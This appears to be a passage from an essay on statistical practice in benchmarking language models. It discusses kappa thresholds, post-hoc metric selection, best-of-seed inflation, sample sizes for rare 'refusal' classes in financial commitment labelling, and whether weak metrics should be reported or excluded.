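*ValueBlindBench* does not show that a kappa of 0.4 separates true rankings from false ones. Chang and colleagues call their thresholds operational, and their headline result would also pass at 0.5. For JF-ICR, they use a simulation to support excluding metrics. With 250 items and four models, the same three metrics passed in at least 95.5% of runs, even when Chang and colleagues raised or lowered the headroom and noise thresholds by half. This shows that the verdict is stable, but because the simulated models always differed in quality, it does not show how often the rule would approve a ranking of equally good models.

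It is better to base a threshold on the mistake it should prevent. To set the noise threshold, the evaluator can simulate equally good models on the benchmark's class counts, with label errors at the assumed rate, and choose the spread they exceed only 5% of the time. To set the minimum class size, the evaluator can start from the precision the claim requires. If a model gets about half of a class right, the standard error of its recall is 0.07 with 50 items, 0.05 with 100 and 0.025 with 400.

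The rule should also specify whether the estimate or its whole confidence interval must clear the threshold. For the criterion "awareness of constraints", kappa was 0.202, with an interval from 0.179 to 0.226. Chang and colleagues had fixed a rule that used the estimate, so the criterion fell in the middle band. A rule that used the lower end of the interval would have halted it.

The evaluator should do all of this before anyone sees the models' scores. If choosing a margin or filtering out uninformative subjects requires data, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend using one part of the data for that and another for ranking, or reserving part of the allowed error rate for the choice. Splitting a small benchmark makes its estimates less precise. Standard errors on half of JF-ICR would be about 1.4 times as large as on the full benchmark.

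Choosing metrics after seeing the results can create agreement between methods of combining rankings. In the audit of JF-ICR, removing one metric usually made the three methods agree, but whether they put Gemini or Qwen third depended on which metric was removed. An analyst who removed metrics one at a time and stopped at the first agreement could have reported either order as robust, depending on which metric they tried first.

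A researcher who chooses between reasonable metrics after seeing the results may bias the ranking without noticing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a comparison in which the winner depended on the metric. A method called COMBO led on validation accuracy at step 40, while another called GSPO led by about 67% on the highest reward reached within the full budget.

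Reporting only the best of many runs inflates scores. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) finds that reporting the best of ten random seeds raises AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.026. This gain is due entirely to chance and nearly vanishes in datasets of 5,000 items, but benchmarks the size of JF-ICR are much less protected from it.

### When the rare class matters most

An investor may care more about refusals than about any other class on the scale. For that investor, reading a refusal to raise the dividend as a weak commitment is a worse mistake than confusing two levels of commitment. Excluding worst-class accuracy from the headline could hide this failure. There is reason to think models do fail this way, since Peng and colleagues found that they frequently confused refusals with neutral answers. In the audit, worst-class accuracy never rose above 0.364, so every model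 misclassified at least 63% of some class under every rubric and temperature.

Combining rankings can also hide rare failures. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, added long random strings to 5% of some models' texts. These models ranked near the bottom on two edit-distance metrics, but a Bradley–Terry ranking hardly changed, because it counts each lost comparison as one loss, however bad the answer is.

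Keeping a rare class in the ranking takes a lot of data. Strong refusals make up 2 of 253 items, so collecting 50 would require about 6,300 randomly drawn exchanges. At Peng and colleagues' average of ten exchanges per document, that means about 630 documents, compared with the eight they used. This estimate is very uncertain because two cases in 253 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. The number needed could therefore be anywhere from 1,800 to 52,000 exchanges.

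Fifty strong refusals would still give a standard error of 0.07 on each model's recall. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 30% of the refusals. An evaluator would then need about 230 strong refusals to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points in recall. Collecting that many would take roughly 29,000 randomly sampled exchanges.

Targeted sampling requires fewer labels. Suppose 6,300 exchanges contain 50 strong refusals, and a search for typical phrases flags 200 exchanges that include 40 of them. If the model finds 36 of these 40, its recall on the flagged exchanges is 0.90. This probably overstates its overall recall, because the search selects explicit refusals, which are probably easier to detect. The evaluator can correct for this by also labelling a random tenth of the other 6,100 exchanges, for a total of 810 labels. That sample should contain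 about one of the ten remaining refusals. If it contains one, that refusal is counted ten times, so estimated recall is 0.92 if the model finds it and 0.72 if it doesn't.

Targeted sampling avoids most of the labelling, but the precision of its estimates depends on how many refusals the search misses. It also changes the mix of classes, which distorts exact accuracy, kappa and precision but not recall. The evaluator has to reweight those three metrics or compute them on a random sample.

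Merging strong and weak refusals takes even less effort. The merged class has 13 items, and reaching 50 would take about 970 random exchanges instead of 6,300. Confusion between the two kinds of refusal, by annotators or models, would no longer matter. The evaluator loses the distinction, which is acceptable for an investor who only wants to know whether the company said no. The evaluator has to merge the classes before anyone sees the scores, because merging can change which model wins.

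Without new data, the evaluator can still report the class as a diagnostic, with plain counts and exact intervals. Finding one strong refusal out of two is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, so the count is useless for ranking. A class of 11 items can't show which of two decent models is better either, but it can reveal a failure serious enough to disqualify a model. If a model misses all 11 weak refusals, the 95% interval for its recall ends at 0.28. If two of those 11 labels were wrong, the interval would end at 0.34, unless the model had also found refusals that the annotators recorded as something else.

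### Leave weak metrics out, or report everything?

Some researchers would rather publish every metric with intervals that reflect its uncertainty and let readers judge. They argue that excluding a metric withholds information on the basis of thresholds someone chose. A wide interval already shows that the estimate is uncertain, and a buyer who cares about refusals can look them up. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises fixing one primary metric beforehand and reporting the secondary ones whether or not they support the main result.

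The case for full reporting holds for the data. If an evaluator leaves out a weak metric's numbers, no one else can notice a failure or dispute the thresholds. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) describes the habit of testing several metrics and highlighting only those on which a model excels, and full reporting guards against this too.

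The argument for reporting scores with intervals is less convincing for headline claims. Four models and five metrics give 30 comparisons. If the models were equally good, one or two comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level on average, and readers and vendors could pick those. Intervals on individual scores also don't show directly which ranks are possible, bootstrap intervals fail for a class of two items, and the usual intervals don't account for wrong labels. To report the uncertainty honestly, the evaluator would have to add rank sets, exact intervals for small classes and a stated allowance for label errors.

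The two positions overlap, since Chang and colleagues also report their failing metrics as diagnostics, but they differ over whether a diagnostic may block a headline claim. It should be able to if the evaluator sets a floor in advance, for example that no model may be reported as first if the whole interval for its recall on refusals is below 0.5. A model that missed all 11 weak refusals would fail this rule, but one that found four would pass because its interval, 0.11 to 0.69, extends above 0.5.
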